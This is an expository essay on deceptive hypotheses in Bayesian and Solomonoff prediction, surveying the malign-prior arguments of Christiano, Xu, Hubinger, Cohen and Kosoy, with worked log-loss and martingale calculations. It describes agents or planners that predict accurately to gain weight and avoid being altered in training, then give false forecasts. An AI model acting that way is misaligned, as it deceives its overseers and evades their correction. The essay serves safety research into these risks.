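# Deceptive hypotheses in Bayesian prediction: gaining posterior weight and losing it by deviating

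## Bayesian mixtures, posterior weight and log loss

A Bayesian predictor forecasts the next observation by averaging the forecasts of many hypotheses, giving a hypothesis more weight the better it has forecast so far. Most hypotheses that come to mind simply describe the world, such as that a coin is fair or that rain follows a falling barometer. But a hypothesis can also be a computer program that simulates agents who know that someone uses its output as a forecast. Those agents could forecast accurately as long as doing so gains them influence, then give a false forecast when that serves them. Mark Xu's essay *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020) summarizes this strategy as "be good at predicting, then exert malign influence".

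A deceptive hypothesis predicts accurately to gain weight and gives false predictions when that serves its aim. Strictly, the aim belongs to the agents whose choices the hypothesis computes. In the 2021 discussion thread *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, Michael Cohen, Paul Christiano and Vanessa Kosoy write about treacherous or malign hypotheses and mean much the same thing. Their interest comes from AI safety, where the worry is a powerful predictor whose forecasts feed into important decisions. A good record does not distinguish a deceptive hypothesis from an honest one. The predictor is protected because a false forecast reduces the hypothesis's weight once an observation has checked it, and the amount of protection can be calculated.

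### Weights and how they change

A hypothesis is a rule that gives a probability to each possible next observation, given the observations so far. *Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) uses sequences of zeros and ones, so the rule takes any finite string of past observations and returns a probability for each of the two possible next outcomes. The probability the rule gives to a whole sequence is the product of the probabilities it gave, at each step, to the outcome that occurred.

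The rule may depend on the entire past. "The coin is fair" ignores the past, but "the coin is fair until the thousandth toss and always lands heads after that" is an equally legitimate hypothesis. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021), a paper on programs that learn to copy a person's actions, allows the person's behaviour and the models of it to change over time in this way. A deceptive hypothesis needs that freedom because it behaves one way for a long time and then another.

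Before any data, each hypothesis has a positive prior weight, its share of belief, and these weights add up to one. A mixture is a predictor that averages its hypotheses' predictions, each multiplied by the hypothesis's current weight. The true hypothesis assigns the same probabilities as the process that produces the data.

Bayes' rule multiplies each hypothesis's prior weight by the probability the hypothesis gave to the observed outcome, then divides by the total of these products so that the weights add up to one. The result is the hypothesis's posterior weight, which serves as its prior weight for the next step. The total is the probability the mixture gave to the outcome, so a hypothesis gains weight exactly when it gave the outcome more probability than the mixture did. The update depends only on these probabilities, so the reason a hypothesis was accurate doesn't affect its weight.

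A simple Bayesian mixture for predicting rain has two hypotheses. The wet-season hypothesis, with prior weight 0.2, gives rain a probability of 0.8 every day, and the dry-season hypothesis, with prior weight 0.8, gives it 0.4. On the first day, the mixture gives rain a probability of 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.48. It rains, so the wet-season weight rises to 0.2 × 0.8 / 0.48, or one third, and the dry-season weight falls to two thirds. It rains again on the second day but not on the third.

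| Day | Weather | Probability from wet-season | Probability from dry-season | Probability from mixture | Wet-season weight after | Dry-season weight after | Odds, dry to wet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | | | | | 0.20 | 0.80 | 4 |
| 1 | rain | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.48 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 2 |
| 2 | rain | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 3 | dry | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 3 |

The last column gives the odds between the two hypotheses, one weight divided by the other, and is the easiest to follow by hand. Bayes' rule divides both weights by the same total, which cancels in the ratio, so each observation multiplies the odds by the ratio of the two probabilities. A rainy day multiplies them by 0.4/0.8, or a half. The dry day multiplies them by 0.6/0.2, or three, which more than reverses the effect of one rainy day, because the wet-season hypothesis assigned dry weather a probability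 of only 0.2. Adding more hypotheses to the mixture would change the weights but not these odds. For a deceptive hypothesis, the relevant odds are its weight divided by the weight of the true hypothesis.

MAP (maximum a posteriori) prediction takes less computation than the mixture because it uses only the forecast of the hypothesis with the highest posterior weight. After the third day, the dry-season hypothesis has the highest weight, so MAP prediction gives rain a probability of 0.4, while the mixture gives it 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.4 = 0.5. Poland and Hutter (2006), in *MDL Convergence Speed for Bernoulli Sequences*, describe MAP prediction as a common substitute when the full average is impractical to compute, though its guarantee is exponentially weaker than the mixture's.

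### Log loss and the limit on its total

Over long records, adding log losses is easier than multiplying probabilities. The log loss of a prediction is minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened, measured in bits. A probability of 1 gives a loss of 0 bits, 1/2 gives 1 bit, 1/4 gives 2 bits, and 1/1024 gives 10 bits. If a hypothesis assigns probability zero to something that then happens, its loss is infinite and its posterior weight is zero from then on.

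Chedid (2026), in *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention*, writes Bayes' rule out in logarithms. The logarithm of a posterior weight is the logarithm of the prior weight, plus the logarithms of all the probabilities the hypothesis gave to what happened, minus a term that every hypothesis shares. Subtract the true hypothesis's version of this from the deceptive one's and the shared term disappears:

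log₂(odds now) = log₂(odds before any data) − (log loss of the deceptive hypothesis − log loss of the true one)

Each additional bit of log loss that one hypothesis incurs relative to the other therefore halves its odds. In the rain example, the dry-season hypothesis incurs 3.381 bits over the three days and the wet-season hypothesis 2.966, a difference of 0.415. The odds in favor of the dry-season hypothesis began at 4, whose base-2 logarithm is 2. Subtracting 0.415 gives 1.585, the logarithm of 3, so the odds fall to 3.

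The standard guarantee for mixtures takes three lines to derive. Let x be any record of observations, M(x) and T(x) the probabilities that the mixture and the true hypothesis give to the whole record, and w the true hypothesis's prior weight.

M(x) ≥ w · T(x)

−log₂ M(x) ≤ −log₂ T(x) + log₂(1/w)

log loss of the mixture − log loss of the true hypothesis ≤ log₂(1/w)

The first line holds because M(x) is a sum of nonnegative terms, one of which is w · T(x). The second takes logarithms and reverses the sign, and the third restores the names. The limit does not depend on the length of the record. If the true hypothesis starts with a thousandth of the weight, the mixture's total log loss exceeds that hypothesis's by at most about 10 bits. If it starts with a millionth, the excess is at most about 20 bits. As Sterkenburg stresses, the result covers every finite sequence, including those that the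 true hypothesis makes very unlikely.

If the wet-season hypothesis is the true one in the rain example, the limit on the mixture's extra loss is log₂(1/0.2), or 2.32 bits. Over the three days the mixture loses 3.29 bits and the true hypothesis loses 2.97, so the mixture has used 0.32 bits of the limit and has 2.00 left. This matches the wet-season weight in the table, which is now 0.25, since log₂(1/0.25) is 2. The remaining limit is always the logarithm of one over the true hypothesis's current weight, because each posterior weight is the prior weight for later predictions and the same derivation applies from any point.

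The guarantee limits the sum of the losses but not when they occur. A ten-bit loss could be spread evenly over a hundred observations, or it could come from a single observation to which the mixture gave about a thousandth of the probability that the true hypothesis gave. Hutter (2007), in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation*, says of such total bounds that "they give no guarantee on the next instance".

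A bound stated in terms of probabilities also leaves open when the errors occur. Inequalities in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (Li and Teng, 2026) imply that the expected sum of the squared differences between the mixture's probabilities and the true ones is at most ln(1/w), or 6.9 when w is one in a thousand. On a yes-or-no question, an error of ten percentage points adds 0.02 to the sum, so the expected number of errors at least that large is at most 345. They could all come in the first year, or one could come later, on a day when someone relies on the forecast.

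The inequality compares the mixture with any hypothesis inside it, whatever the world is like. The claim that the mixture does nearly as well as the truth also needs realizability, meaning that the true hypothesis is in the mixture with a prior weight above zero. Cohen and colleagues say this is the only assumption they make about the person their program imitates, and Poland and Hutter warn that learning can fail very badly without it. If the true hypothesis is missing, the guarantee has to be stated relative to the best benign hypothesis in the mixture, where "benign" means that the hypothesis only tries to predict.

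The bound also holds only for the exact mixture. Li and Teng consider a trained model whose log loss is within η bits of the mixture's, on average over data drawn from the mixture. Its extra error under the true hypothesis, which has prior weight w, can be on the order of η/w. If w is one in a million and η is a hundredth of a bit, that is on the order of ten thousand bits, compared with a bound of about twenty for the exact mixture. This is because data from a hypothesis with a millionth of the weight make up about a millionth of the average, so a model can predict them badly with little effect on its average loss.

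### Prior weight as description length

None of the derivations depends on where the prior weights come from. The standard example is the Solomonoff prior, which Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964. Its hypotheses are computer programs, and a program ℓ bits long has weight 2^−ℓ, the chance that ℓ tosses of a fair coin spell it out. The weights sum to at most one if no complete program is the beginning of another.

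Under this prior, log₂(1/w) equals the description length ℓ. So if the shortest program for the true hypothesis is 500 bits long, the guarantee is that the mixture's log loss exceeds that hypothesis's by at most about 500 bits over all time.

Hutter gives an example of how unevenly the Solomonoff mixture's errors can be distributed. After an unbroken run of ones, the probability the mixture gives to a zero at step n is roughly 2^(−K(n)), where K(n) is the length of the shortest program that outputs n. This is tiny for most n but jumps whenever n has a short description, so the mixture gives a zero more probability at step 2^20 than at a nearby step with no short description. The reason is that a program that prints ones up to step n and then a zero has to contain n, and a simple n takes few bits to write down. Such programs agree with the data up to some point and then depart from it, without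 having any aim, and there are always some that the data have not yet ruled out.

The Solomonoff prior is a disputed idealisation. Chedid explains that no computer can calculate it, because that would require knowing which programs will eventually print the data seen so far, and no general method can determine this for every program. Program length also depends on the programming language. Translating programs between any two general-purpose languages adds at most a fixed length, so the choice of language is usually considered harmless, but Sterkenburg points out that for a given sequence one can choose two languages that make the difference in length as large as one likes. Sterkenburg also doubts that the preference for short programs contributes to the guarantee, which rests on the first line of the derivation and holds for any prior that gives the true hypothesis some weight.

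Program length does affect the prior odds between two particular hypotheses, but only through the difference between their lengths. If the program for a deceptive hypothesis is 20 bits shorter than the program for the true one, the prior odds are about a million to one in favour of the deceptive hypothesis.

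## Why a deceptive hypothesis might start with more weight than the true one

The log prior ratio is the base-2 logarithm of the odds of the deceptive hypothesis against the true one before any data, so it measures how many bits ahead the deceptive hypothesis starts. The deceptive hypothesis can lose that many bits in total through false predictions before it falls behind. Under the Solomonoff prior, the ratio is the number of bits by which the deceptive program is shorter. Paul Christiano and Evan Hubinger, both AI alignment researchers, have each given a reason why the ratio could be positive, although one would expect it to be negative because a deceptive hypothesis has to know the truth and then do something extra. Christiano's reason concerns the universal prior (another name for the Solomonoff prior), and Hubinger's concerns the goals of trained models.

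### Short programs that contain agents

Christiano's argument, published in a 2016 blog post, begins with the length of the true hypothesis. Suppose the data are the bits from one camera. A program that generates them from physics needs the laws of nature and the universe's starting conditions, which may be short. It also needs instructions for finding the camera in the universe and turning its state into bits. Kosoy calls such instructions "bridge rules" in *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*. Christiano thinks they make up nearly all of the program's length.

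The argument needs three premises. One is that short programs can contain worlds with planning agents. In *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, Xu estimates the length of such a program using Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a few fixed rules and can produce very complicated patterns. The rules take six bytes in the most favourable programming language and 32 to 96 in others. Xu adds eight bytes for a starting pattern from which intelligent life could arise and two for a rule that reads one cell at long intervals, for a total of about 16 bytes, or 128 bits. The eight-byte figure is the least certain. People have found a 12-cell pattern that copies itself in a variant of the game, but the step from there to intelligence is a guess, and Xu's own range for such a world is 10 to 1000 bytes.

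Another premise is that some of these agents would try to influence predictors in other worlds. Agents who discover that their physics is simple can infer that their world is one of the programs in the Solomonoff prior. If someone elsewhere bases decisions on that prior, whatever happens at the location where the program reads its output becomes part of that person's forecast. The argument needs only a few civilisations to care about this. If one in a thousand does, the weight falls by a factor of a thousand, or about 10 bits.

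The agents cannot see where the program reads its output, but they can work out which places have the shortest descriptions and control several at once. For example, Xu describes a program that simulates our universe and, from the year 2100, outputs a 1 every hour if there is a cubic metre of iron on the Moon. Humans could control that output, though the program is too long to have much prior weight.

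The remaining premise, on which most of the advantage depends, is that the agents can single out the data that matter using fewer bits than a physical description would. A plain physical description needs extra length to exclude data from places such as the inside of a star or a dust cloud. Agents who want influence will imitate only data that feed a predictor whose forecasts affect decisions, so they choose from a shorter list, which takes fewer bits. Participants in the debate call this the anthropic update. Xu guesses that between one in a million and one in a billion universes use a version of the prior that favours the agents' own world, and that one decision in a thousand is important. On those guesses, ignoring all the other cases gains the agents 30 to 40 bits on the ones they care about.

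We can combine the three premises by adding up the bits each hypothesis needs. The true hypothesis needs P + L bits, where P bits describe our physics and L bits locate the camera among everything in our universe. The deceptive hypothesis needs W + q + P + S bits. W bits describe the agents' world and the reading rule, q bits account for the chance that the agents try at all, P bits describe our physics, which the agents also have to settle on, and S bits locate the camera on the short list.

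log prior ratio = (P + L) − (W + q + P + S) = (L − S) − (W + q)

The deceptive hypothesis starts with more weight than the true one if knowing which data matters saves more bits than the agents' world adds. With W at 128 bits and q at 10, the saving has to exceed 138 bits, and the 30 to 40 bits above cover less than a third of that. The rest would have to come from excluding places that feed no predictor at all, and Xu gives no figure for this. Xu points out that the data behind an important decision would contain at least a megabyte of information, which is far more than 1000 bytes. A megabyte is large enough to allow a saving of 138 bits, but that doesn't establish that one exists, because the true hypothesis can use the same megabyte.

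The argument may not depend on program length. David Matolcsi (2024), in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument*, imagines an honest, superintelligent oracle. Humans in a dispute with an alien civilisation ask it how likely their president would be, ten years later, to approve of having gone to war or of having given in. Ordinary calculation favours war. The oracle then recalls the philosopher Nick Bostrom's simulation argument and considers whether it is in a simulation. If it is, what happens after the decision depends on whoever runs the simulation, and an honest forecast has to allow for that. The deceptive hypothesis here is "this is a simulation, and its owners will step in".

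Counting simulations gives another estimate of the ratio. Cole Wyeth (2025), in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, calls the predictor's universe Predictoria and the simulating one Adversaria, and quotes a calculation by Wei Dai. Dai assumes that the two universes share their laws of physics and differ only in starting conditions. The program for the real Predictoria then consists of the laws, its starting conditions and a pointer to the planet, while the program for a simulated copy consists of the same laws, Adversaria's starting conditions and a pointer to the simulation. The two programs are roughly the same length, so each copy gets about as much weight as the original. If Adversaria runs a trillion copies, together they outweigh the original by about 40 bits. This result also depends on Dai's stated assumption that civilisations like ours become simulators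 fairly often.

### What the agents would have to know and do

Cohen objects that agents inside a program cannot learn what it outputs. In a prior built from Turing machines, which are simple idealised computers, the instructions for writing output are separate from those that simulate the agents' world. For every machine that writes a 1 in a given state, an equally simple one writes a 0, and the agents cannot observe which one they are in. They can infer only that the output has matched the data so far, because they are still being simulated. Their best policy would then be to change nothing, since a false forecast could end the simulation.

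Christiano replies that the agents don't need to know the rule. A rule that reads exactly one camera on Earth is a strange and lengthy addition to a world's program, so the agents only need to control places that a larger share of rules would read. They could write the data into the most energetic events in their universe, or build vast numbers of copies. Christiano supposes, with deliberately arbitrary numbers, that a fraction 2^−1000 of reading rules pick out the camera and 2^−600 pick out the most energetic events. Agents who control those events would then have a 400-bit advantage on the reading rule, before subtracting the bits needed to choose which data to imitate. Christiano seems right that the true hypothesis also needs bits to specify its reading rule. It is harder to say whether agents would go to such trouble on a guess, and Cohen thinks the story has them gamble at each step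 instead of planning sensibly.

A benign program might also use the agents' shortcut, picking out the data that matter directly, without the agents. Christiano doubts that such a program would be short, because it would have to define the universal prior inside its own language, and defining even a simple language within itself takes more bits than defining the simplest worlds. Cohen answers that the agents face the same overhead when they work out which predictors to target.

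In *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, Kosoy instead proposes changing the prior. She would draw the physics from the Solomonoff prior and the bridge rules from a separate prior that penalises long rules only slightly if they are easy to compute. Locating the camera would then reduce any hypothesis's prior weight only slightly, and the agents would lose most of their advantage in locating it. Christiano worries that the prior makes mistakes besides the bridge rules, and that an attacker needs only one. Kosoy thinks many mistakes would be useless to an attacker, because agents who evolve in worlds that a biased prior favours will tend to share the bias and aim at worlds like their own.

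Xu considers some practical objections. The simplest places to read from may lie too early in a world's history for its inhabitants to control, but the data on Earth also start late, so the true hypothesis loses weight for that too. Simulating other worlds takes enormous computation, but the amount is roughly fixed however many targets a civilisation has. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist (2024), in *Am I confused about the "malign universal prior" argument?*, raises a more basic problem. The universal prior is uncomputable, so agents who live inside a computer program cannot simulate anyone who uses it exactly. The argument can then apply at best to predictors that approximate the prior.

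Wyeth used to reject the argument, reasoning that if the universal prior gives simulations substantial weight, perhaps we should too, and then there is no attack. Wyeth's view changed because Solomonoff induction does not assume that it is computed inside the world it predicts. Any real predictor is part of its universe, and its data come from sensors that somebody built. Under the universal prior, that is a surprising coincidence. Agents in Adversaria simulate only decision makers, so their hypothesis accounts for the coincidence and needs far fewer bits to specify the right planet. On this account, the advantage comes from a specific error in the prior that a better-designed predictor might avoid.

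Wyeth was only partly persuaded, because the argument still depends on many assumptions about Adversaria. Its physics must be simple, and intelligent life must evolve there without the program specifying it. Life must also appear fairly early, since a pointer to a very late time may be long, a point Wyeth credits to the researcher Abram Demski. Xu had argued that large numbers can have short descriptions, but this helps only if the agents can wait for a time that has one. The inhabitants must care a great deal about worlds they can never touch, have computing power to spare, and perhaps coordinate with others who want to influence the prediction. Predictoria must be computable and able to reason about Adversaria. Wyeth guesses that the universal prior "probably isn't malign" in practice, partly because the simulation hypothesis loses weight as moments suited to an intervention pass without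 one.

### How long a goal is

Hubinger's argument, from *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, needs no simulated worlds. It compares two planners that a training process might produce. Each picks the action with the highest expected utility, where utility is a numerical score for how well an outcome meets the planner's goal. The two share the machinery for foreseeing consequences and searching through actions. They differ in their goals: the aligned planner has the one its trainers intended and the deceptive planner has some other. Writing K for the length of the shortest program:

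K(aligned planner) − K(deceptive planner) ≈ K(intended goal) − K(other goal)

The left side is the log prior ratio. The aligned planner has to specify the whole intended goal, because a rough version would lead to mistakes in training. The deceptive planner can perform well in training with almost any goal, including a very short one. Suppose it wants as many written prime numbers as possible and understands that training is under way. Predicting badly now would get it altered or discarded, so it predicts well and waits. If the intended goal takes, say, 300 bits and the prime-number goal takes 50, the deceptive planner starts with a log prior 250 bits higher.

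Kosoy disputes two parts of this. She proposes training a predictor entirely on artificial environments, drawn from the same prior that is supposed to contain the real world, so that the planner could not tell training from deployment and would never know when to stop behaving well. Hubinger doubts that any competitive system could be kept so ignorant, since text from the internet would let it tell the two apart. Kosoy also says that the goal she has in mind is short, a formula that rewards confident, correct predictions and gives nothing for asking the user instead. This second point seems strong where prediction is the only job, because "say what comes next" is a much shorter goal than "act as people would want". The comparison also applies only when both hypotheses are planners, because a true hypothesis that simulates the process behind the data has no goal or search machinery, and the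 shared parts no longer cancel.

Applying the comparison to neural networks also requires an assumption about which kind of Bayesian prediction their training resembles. Hubinger treats gradient descent, the usual training method, as something like MAP prediction with a prior that favours simplicity. Kosoy expects effective learning algorithms to behave more like the full Bayesian average.

### Whether the honest part is shorter

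Cohen's main objection applies to both arguments. A deceptive hypothesis has to compute the truth and also decide when and how to depart from it, so the part that computes the truth should be a shorter hypothesis on its own. Xu answers a simpler version of this objection, that a predictor which is accurate for a while and then switches must be longer than one that never switches. Xu argues that the switch adds no length because the simulated agents decide to make it, so the program doesn't have to contain it. This doesn't answer Cohen's version, because the agents still have to work out the truth before they can misreport it.

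Christiano's answer is that a subroutine can be longer than the program that runs it. Suppose the true hypothesis is a simulation of a particular person. Another hypothesis could run a short program, treat its output as a second program, and run that. A self-extracting archive similarly unpacks and starts an application larger than itself. A person can be compressed, so the indirect hypothesis would be shorter than the direct one, even though it ends up running the direct one.

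One could then keep the archive and remove the lying. Christiano expects this response and says the whole disagreement is about this point. If the reasoning that finds the truth could always stand alone as a hypothesis, the simplest model would be safe and nobody would need a further solution.

In the same thread, Hubinger describes a program for which the separation might fail. Its whole structure could be "think up good strategies for achieving X, then do those". It works out the truth only while running, because the truth is useful for X, and it contains no separate truth-finding component to copy out. Kosoy replies that accurate prediction could replace X, and that a search strong enough to find the truth for the sake of X would also find it for the sake of accuracy. Hubinger responds that the replacement goal is longer to specify than an arbitrary X, so they are again disputing how many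 bits the intended goal takes.

Cohen also asks why the process would stop after one round. If a deceptive hypothesis beats the true one on data from our world, a second should beat the first on data the first generates, and so on without end. According to Christiano, the first wins by replacing a bad prior with a better one, which it uses to find the truth sooner, and there is no reason for that to happen twice. This fits Wyeth's view that the advantage comes from an error in the prior.

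### Guesses at the size

Cohen's best guess is that the log prior ratio is negative, so the true hypothesis starts with more weight. Christiano thinks this is clearly wrong in the limit of very large models, where the hypotheses would include simple worlds full of planning agents, and probably wrong for smaller models. Cohen replies that running the true hypothesis inside such a world may add meaningful overhead.

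Christiano's estimate compares the gap in length between the models with their total length. If the models are a trillion bits long, it would not be surprising for the intended one to need 100 bits more than an effective deceptive one, which would give the deceptive one starting odds of about 10^30 to one. Christiano would even find it odd for the shortest models of each kind to be within 0.0000001% of each other in length, which at a trillion bits is still 1000 bits. The exception would be a model whose skills and values are cleanly separate, so that one could change the goal and leave everything else alone. Hubinger's two planners are such a case, and the ratio between them depends only on the difference between their goals. Without that separation, a gap of hundreds of bits is easy to imagine, but the size of the gap alone doesn't show which model would be shorter. In *Formal Solution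 to the Inner Alignment Problem*, Christiano calls this position "much more agnostic" than Cohen's, but gives significant probability to deceptive hypotheses together outweighing the true one by a factor of 2^100 or more.

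## How accurate prediction raises a deceptive hypothesis's posterior weight

The estimates of the log prior ratio range from below zero to hundreds of bits, and all of them apply before any data arrive. As data arrive, a deceptive hypothesis that predicts well can go from almost no weight to almost all of it. If it copies the true hypothesis's predictions exactly, it gains weight relative to every worse predictor but not relative to the true hypothesis, because each observation multiplies both of their weights by the same factor.

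### A worked example

Suppose the data are a fully determined sequence of zeros and ones, so the true hypothesis gives each digit probability 1. The true hypothesis has prior weight 2^−20, about one in a million. A deceptive hypothesis has prior weight 2^−10, about one in a thousand, and for now makes the same predictions. The log prior ratio is 10 bits, which is small compared with the figures Christiano considers plausible. The remaining 99.9% of the prior weight belongs to the hypothesis that each digit is a fair coin toss.

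The coin hypothesis assigns each observation probability 1/2 and the other two assign it probability 1, so each observation halves the coin's odds against each of them.

| Observations | Weight of fair-coin hypothesis | Weight of deceptive hypothesis | Weight of true hypothesis | Odds, deceptive to true | Mixture's probability for the correct next digit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.90% | 0.10% | 1 in 1,048,576 | 1024 | 0.5005 |
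| 5 | 96.96% | 3.03% | 1 in 33,761 | 1024 | 0.5152 |
| 10 | 49.95% | 50.00% | 1 in 2048 | 1024 | 0.7502 |
| 15 | 3.02% | 96.88% | 1 in 1057 | 1024 | 0.9849 |
| 20 | 0.10% | 99.81% | 1 in 1026 | 1024 | 0.9995 |
| 30 | 0.0001% | 99.90% | 1 in 1025 | 1024 | 0.9999995 |

After 10 observations the deceptive hypothesis holds about half the weight, and after 20 it holds about 99.8%. Its odds against the true hypothesis are 1024 to 1 in every row, including the first, where both weights are too small to affect the forecast. As the coin hypothesis loses weight, the deceptive and true hypotheses gain by the same factor. The true hypothesis's weight rises about a thousandfold and then levels off, because the only remaining rival with significant weight makes the same predictions. More observations of this kind would not change the odds.

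The priors limit how much posterior weight a deceptive hypothesis can gain by copying the true one. The deceptive hypothesis has prior weight d, and the true one has prior weight w. Both give the record x the probability T(x), so the mixture gives it at least (d + w) · T(x). The deceptive hypothesis's posterior weight is d · T(x) divided by the mixture's probability for x, so it can't exceed d/(d + w). In this example the limit is 1024/1025, and the weight in the last row of the table is almost equal to it.

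While the deceptive hypothesis copies the true one, it improves the mixture's predictions. Over the whole run the mixture loses almost exactly 10 bits, although the guarantee for a true hypothesis with prior weight 2^−20 allows it to lose 20. If the deceptive hypothesis's prior weight had gone to the coin instead, the mixture would have lost all 20 bits and taken about ten more observations to start forecasting well. Once the coin's posterior weight is negligible, only deviations by the deceptive hypothesis could use up the remaining log₂(1025) ≈ 10 bits of the guarantee.

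MAP prediction switches more abruptly. After the tenth observation, the deceptive hypothesis has slightly more posterior weight than the coin hypothesis, and MAP predicts with it alone from then on. MAP never selects the true hypothesis, though for now the true and deceptive hypotheses make the same predictions.

A market works the same way. In the model in *Learning in Markets with Heterogeneous Agents* (Easley, Kolumbus and Tardos, 2025), each asset pays out if a particular state of the world occurs, and investors divide their wealth among the assets. An asset's price is the average fraction of wealth that investors put on it, weighted by their wealth, so prices correspond to the mixture's probabilities and wealth to posterior weight. An investor's wealth depends on prices, and so on how everyone else bets, but prices cancel in the ratio between two investors' wealth. That ratio changes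 only with the fractions the two put on the state that occurred. Someone who copies a perfectly informed investor therefore takes money from the badly informed at the same rate as the original, and never becomes richer relative to the original.

### How long the other hypotheses last

The deceptive hypothesis overtakes the coin quickly because the coin loses a full bit with each observation. A hypothesis that gave the correct digit a probability of 0.9 would lose only 0.15 bits each time, so a 10-bit lead over the deceptive hypothesis would last 66 observations instead of 10. A lower prior weight would likewise only delay the deceptive hypothesis. If it started at 2^−500 and the true hypothesis at 2^−510, the coin would keep most of the posterior weight for about 500 observations, and at the end the odds of the deceptive hypothesis over the true one would again be 1024 to 1.

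According to Cohen and colleagues, the true hypothesis can gain weight at very different rates. If half of the hypotheses confidently predict one thing and half another, a single observation nearly doubles the true hypothesis's weight. If instead many hypotheses of similar weight each disagree with the true one at only one step, and that step is different for each, the data rule them out one at a time, so each observation barely changes the true hypothesis's weight.

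Christiano worried that a correct model of a person would have an astronomically small prior weight, making any guarantee based on that weight useless. In *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, Cohen replied that at least half of the models with more prior weight than the truth would probably have failed to predict a given paragraph of text, so early data should remove them very quickly. The remaining models can predict correctly, and by then the true model's weight is roughly its prior weight divided by that of the deceptive models. The worked example ends in this state, with the true model at 1 in 1025. Christiano accepted that this would happen "for a while" but thought the step needed a proper analysis, since any theorem would depend on it.

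The example also assumes that the deceptive hypothesis knows the truth from the first observation, whereas simulated agents would more likely have to work it out. Suppose they forecast with their own mixture, which gives the true hypothesis a weight of one eighth. The guarantee for mixtures applies to them too, so they lose at most 3 bits more than the true hypothesis does, and the odds of the deceptive hypothesis against the true one fall from 1024 to no less than 128. This is one way to read Christiano's claim that a deceptive hypothesis wins by replacing a bad prior with a better one. Its starting weight, multiplied by the weight its agents give to the truth, only has to exceed the weight the original prior gave to the truth directly, and here 2^−13 exceeds 2^−20. The agents' learning still limits only how much they lose to the true hypothesis and never gains them anything on it.

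### When the data are random

With random data, an exact copy's odds against the true hypothesis still stay constant, because the two assign the same probability to every outcome. But a hypothesis that assigns different probabilities can now gain odds by chance. If the true hypothesis is that a coin is fair and another is that it always lands heads, each head doubles the second one's odds. Ten heads in a row raise them 1024-fold, even though the coin is fair.

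What it can't do is gain on average. Let t and d stand for the probabilities that the true and the deceptive hypothesis give to an outcome, and suppose first that the true one rules nothing out. The odds are multiplied by d/t, and this happens with probability t, so the expected factor is

sum over outcomes of t · (d/t) = sum over outcomes of d = 1

The expected odds after the next observation therefore equal the odds now. Such a quantity is called a martingale, and *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data* (2020) proves in this way that posterior odds against a true model are a martingale. If the rival gives some probability to outcomes that have probability zero under the true hypothesis, those outcomes drop out of the sum and the expected odds fall. The odds are then a supermartingale, which on average stays level or goes down. The coin in the worked example is an extreme case,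 since half of its probability always goes to a digit that cannot occur.

A false hypothesis's odds against the true one can shrink in nearly every long sequence of observations even though their expected value stays constant. If a coin is again fair and a rival hypothesis gives heads a probability of 0.6, a head multiplies the rival's odds by 1.2 and a tail by 0.8, which averages to 1. In bits, a head adds 0.263 and a tail subtracts 0.322, an average loss of 0.029 per toss. After a thousand tosses the rival will typically have lost about 29 bits. The expected odds stay constant only because the odds become enormous in rare sequences with very many heads.

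Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, consider observations drawn independently from one fixed distribution. The log odds of the true hypothesis against a rival start at the log prior ratio. Each observation raises them, on average, by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the standard measure of how far one distribution is from another, which is zero if the rival is an exact copy. They also prove that, for such observations, the weight of the true hypothesis almost surely tends to 1, provided that no two hypotheses are the same distribution. The proof gives no protection against a deceptive hypothesis, whose predictions may depend on the whole past and so can match those of the true hypothesis for any length of time. Bengio and colleagues note that the result can fail when the observations are not independent draws.

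### Ville's inequality

A lucky run can raise the odds, but the chance that they ever reach k times their starting value is at most 1/k, however long the data continue. This bound is Ville's inequality, from Jean Ville's 1939 thesis, which introduced martingales into probability theory, according to *Test Martingales, Bayes Factors and p-Values* (Shafer, Shen and colleagues, 2009).

In outline, the proof treats the factor by which the rival's odds have changed as a gambler's fortune. The gambler starts with one dollar and bets against the true hypothesis at the odds it offers, never risking more than the money in hand, and stops on first reaching k dollars. The bets are fair, so the average fortune at any later time is still one dollar (or less, if some bets were wasted on impossible outcomes). If a fraction p of such gamblers have stopped by then, each of them has at least k dollars and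 none of the others is in debt. So p · k is at most 1, and p is at most 1/k.

Statisticians use the same result to test hypotheses while data are still coming in. *Bits per Spike as a Betting Game* (2026) explains that if a gambler's wealth ever passes 20 times the starting stake, one can reject the hypothesis that set the odds, with at most a 5% chance of rejecting it if it is true.

The bound can be exact, as the all-heads rival shows. Its odds rise 1024-fold only after ten heads in a row, which has probability 1/1024. For a 1000-fold rise the bound is slightly loose, because the odds jump from 512 to 1024 times their starting value. *Improving Wald's (approximate) sequential probability ratio test by avoiding overshoot* (2024) gives the general condition that the inequality is exact only if the process never jumps past the threshold. Lattimore, Hutter and Sunehag (2013), in *Concentration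 and Confidence for Discrete Bayesian Sequence Predictors*, use the same pair of hypotheses to show that a mixture's total error can sometimes be large. During a long run of heads, the mixture assigns a high probability to heads on the next flip, while the true probability remains one half.

The inequality limits how much luck can help a deceptive hypothesis, whether it starts ahead or behind. If it starts 10 bits ahead, the chance that it will ever be 20 bits ahead is at most one in 1024. If Cohen is right that it starts behind, say by 10 bits, the chance that it ever catches up is also at most one in 1024. These limits hold however clever the simulated agents are, because the derivation uses only the fact that their probabilities add up to one. Knowing the true probabilities exactly lets them avoid losing ground, but they cannot expect to gain any.

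The same limit applies to a large population of deceptive hypotheses taken together. With enough of them, one is almost certain to have a lucky run, but the others' losses offset its gains. The sum of their odds against the true hypothesis is also a martingale (or a supermartingale), so the chance that it ever rises k-fold is still at most 1/k.

### Why the true hypothesis is not pushed out

The same sum explains a remark of Cohen's in *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, that the inverse of the posterior weight on the truth does not go up in expectation. All the weights add up to one. Dividing them all by the weight of the true hypothesis gives

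1 / (weight of the true hypothesis) = 1 + sum of the odds of all other hypotheses against it
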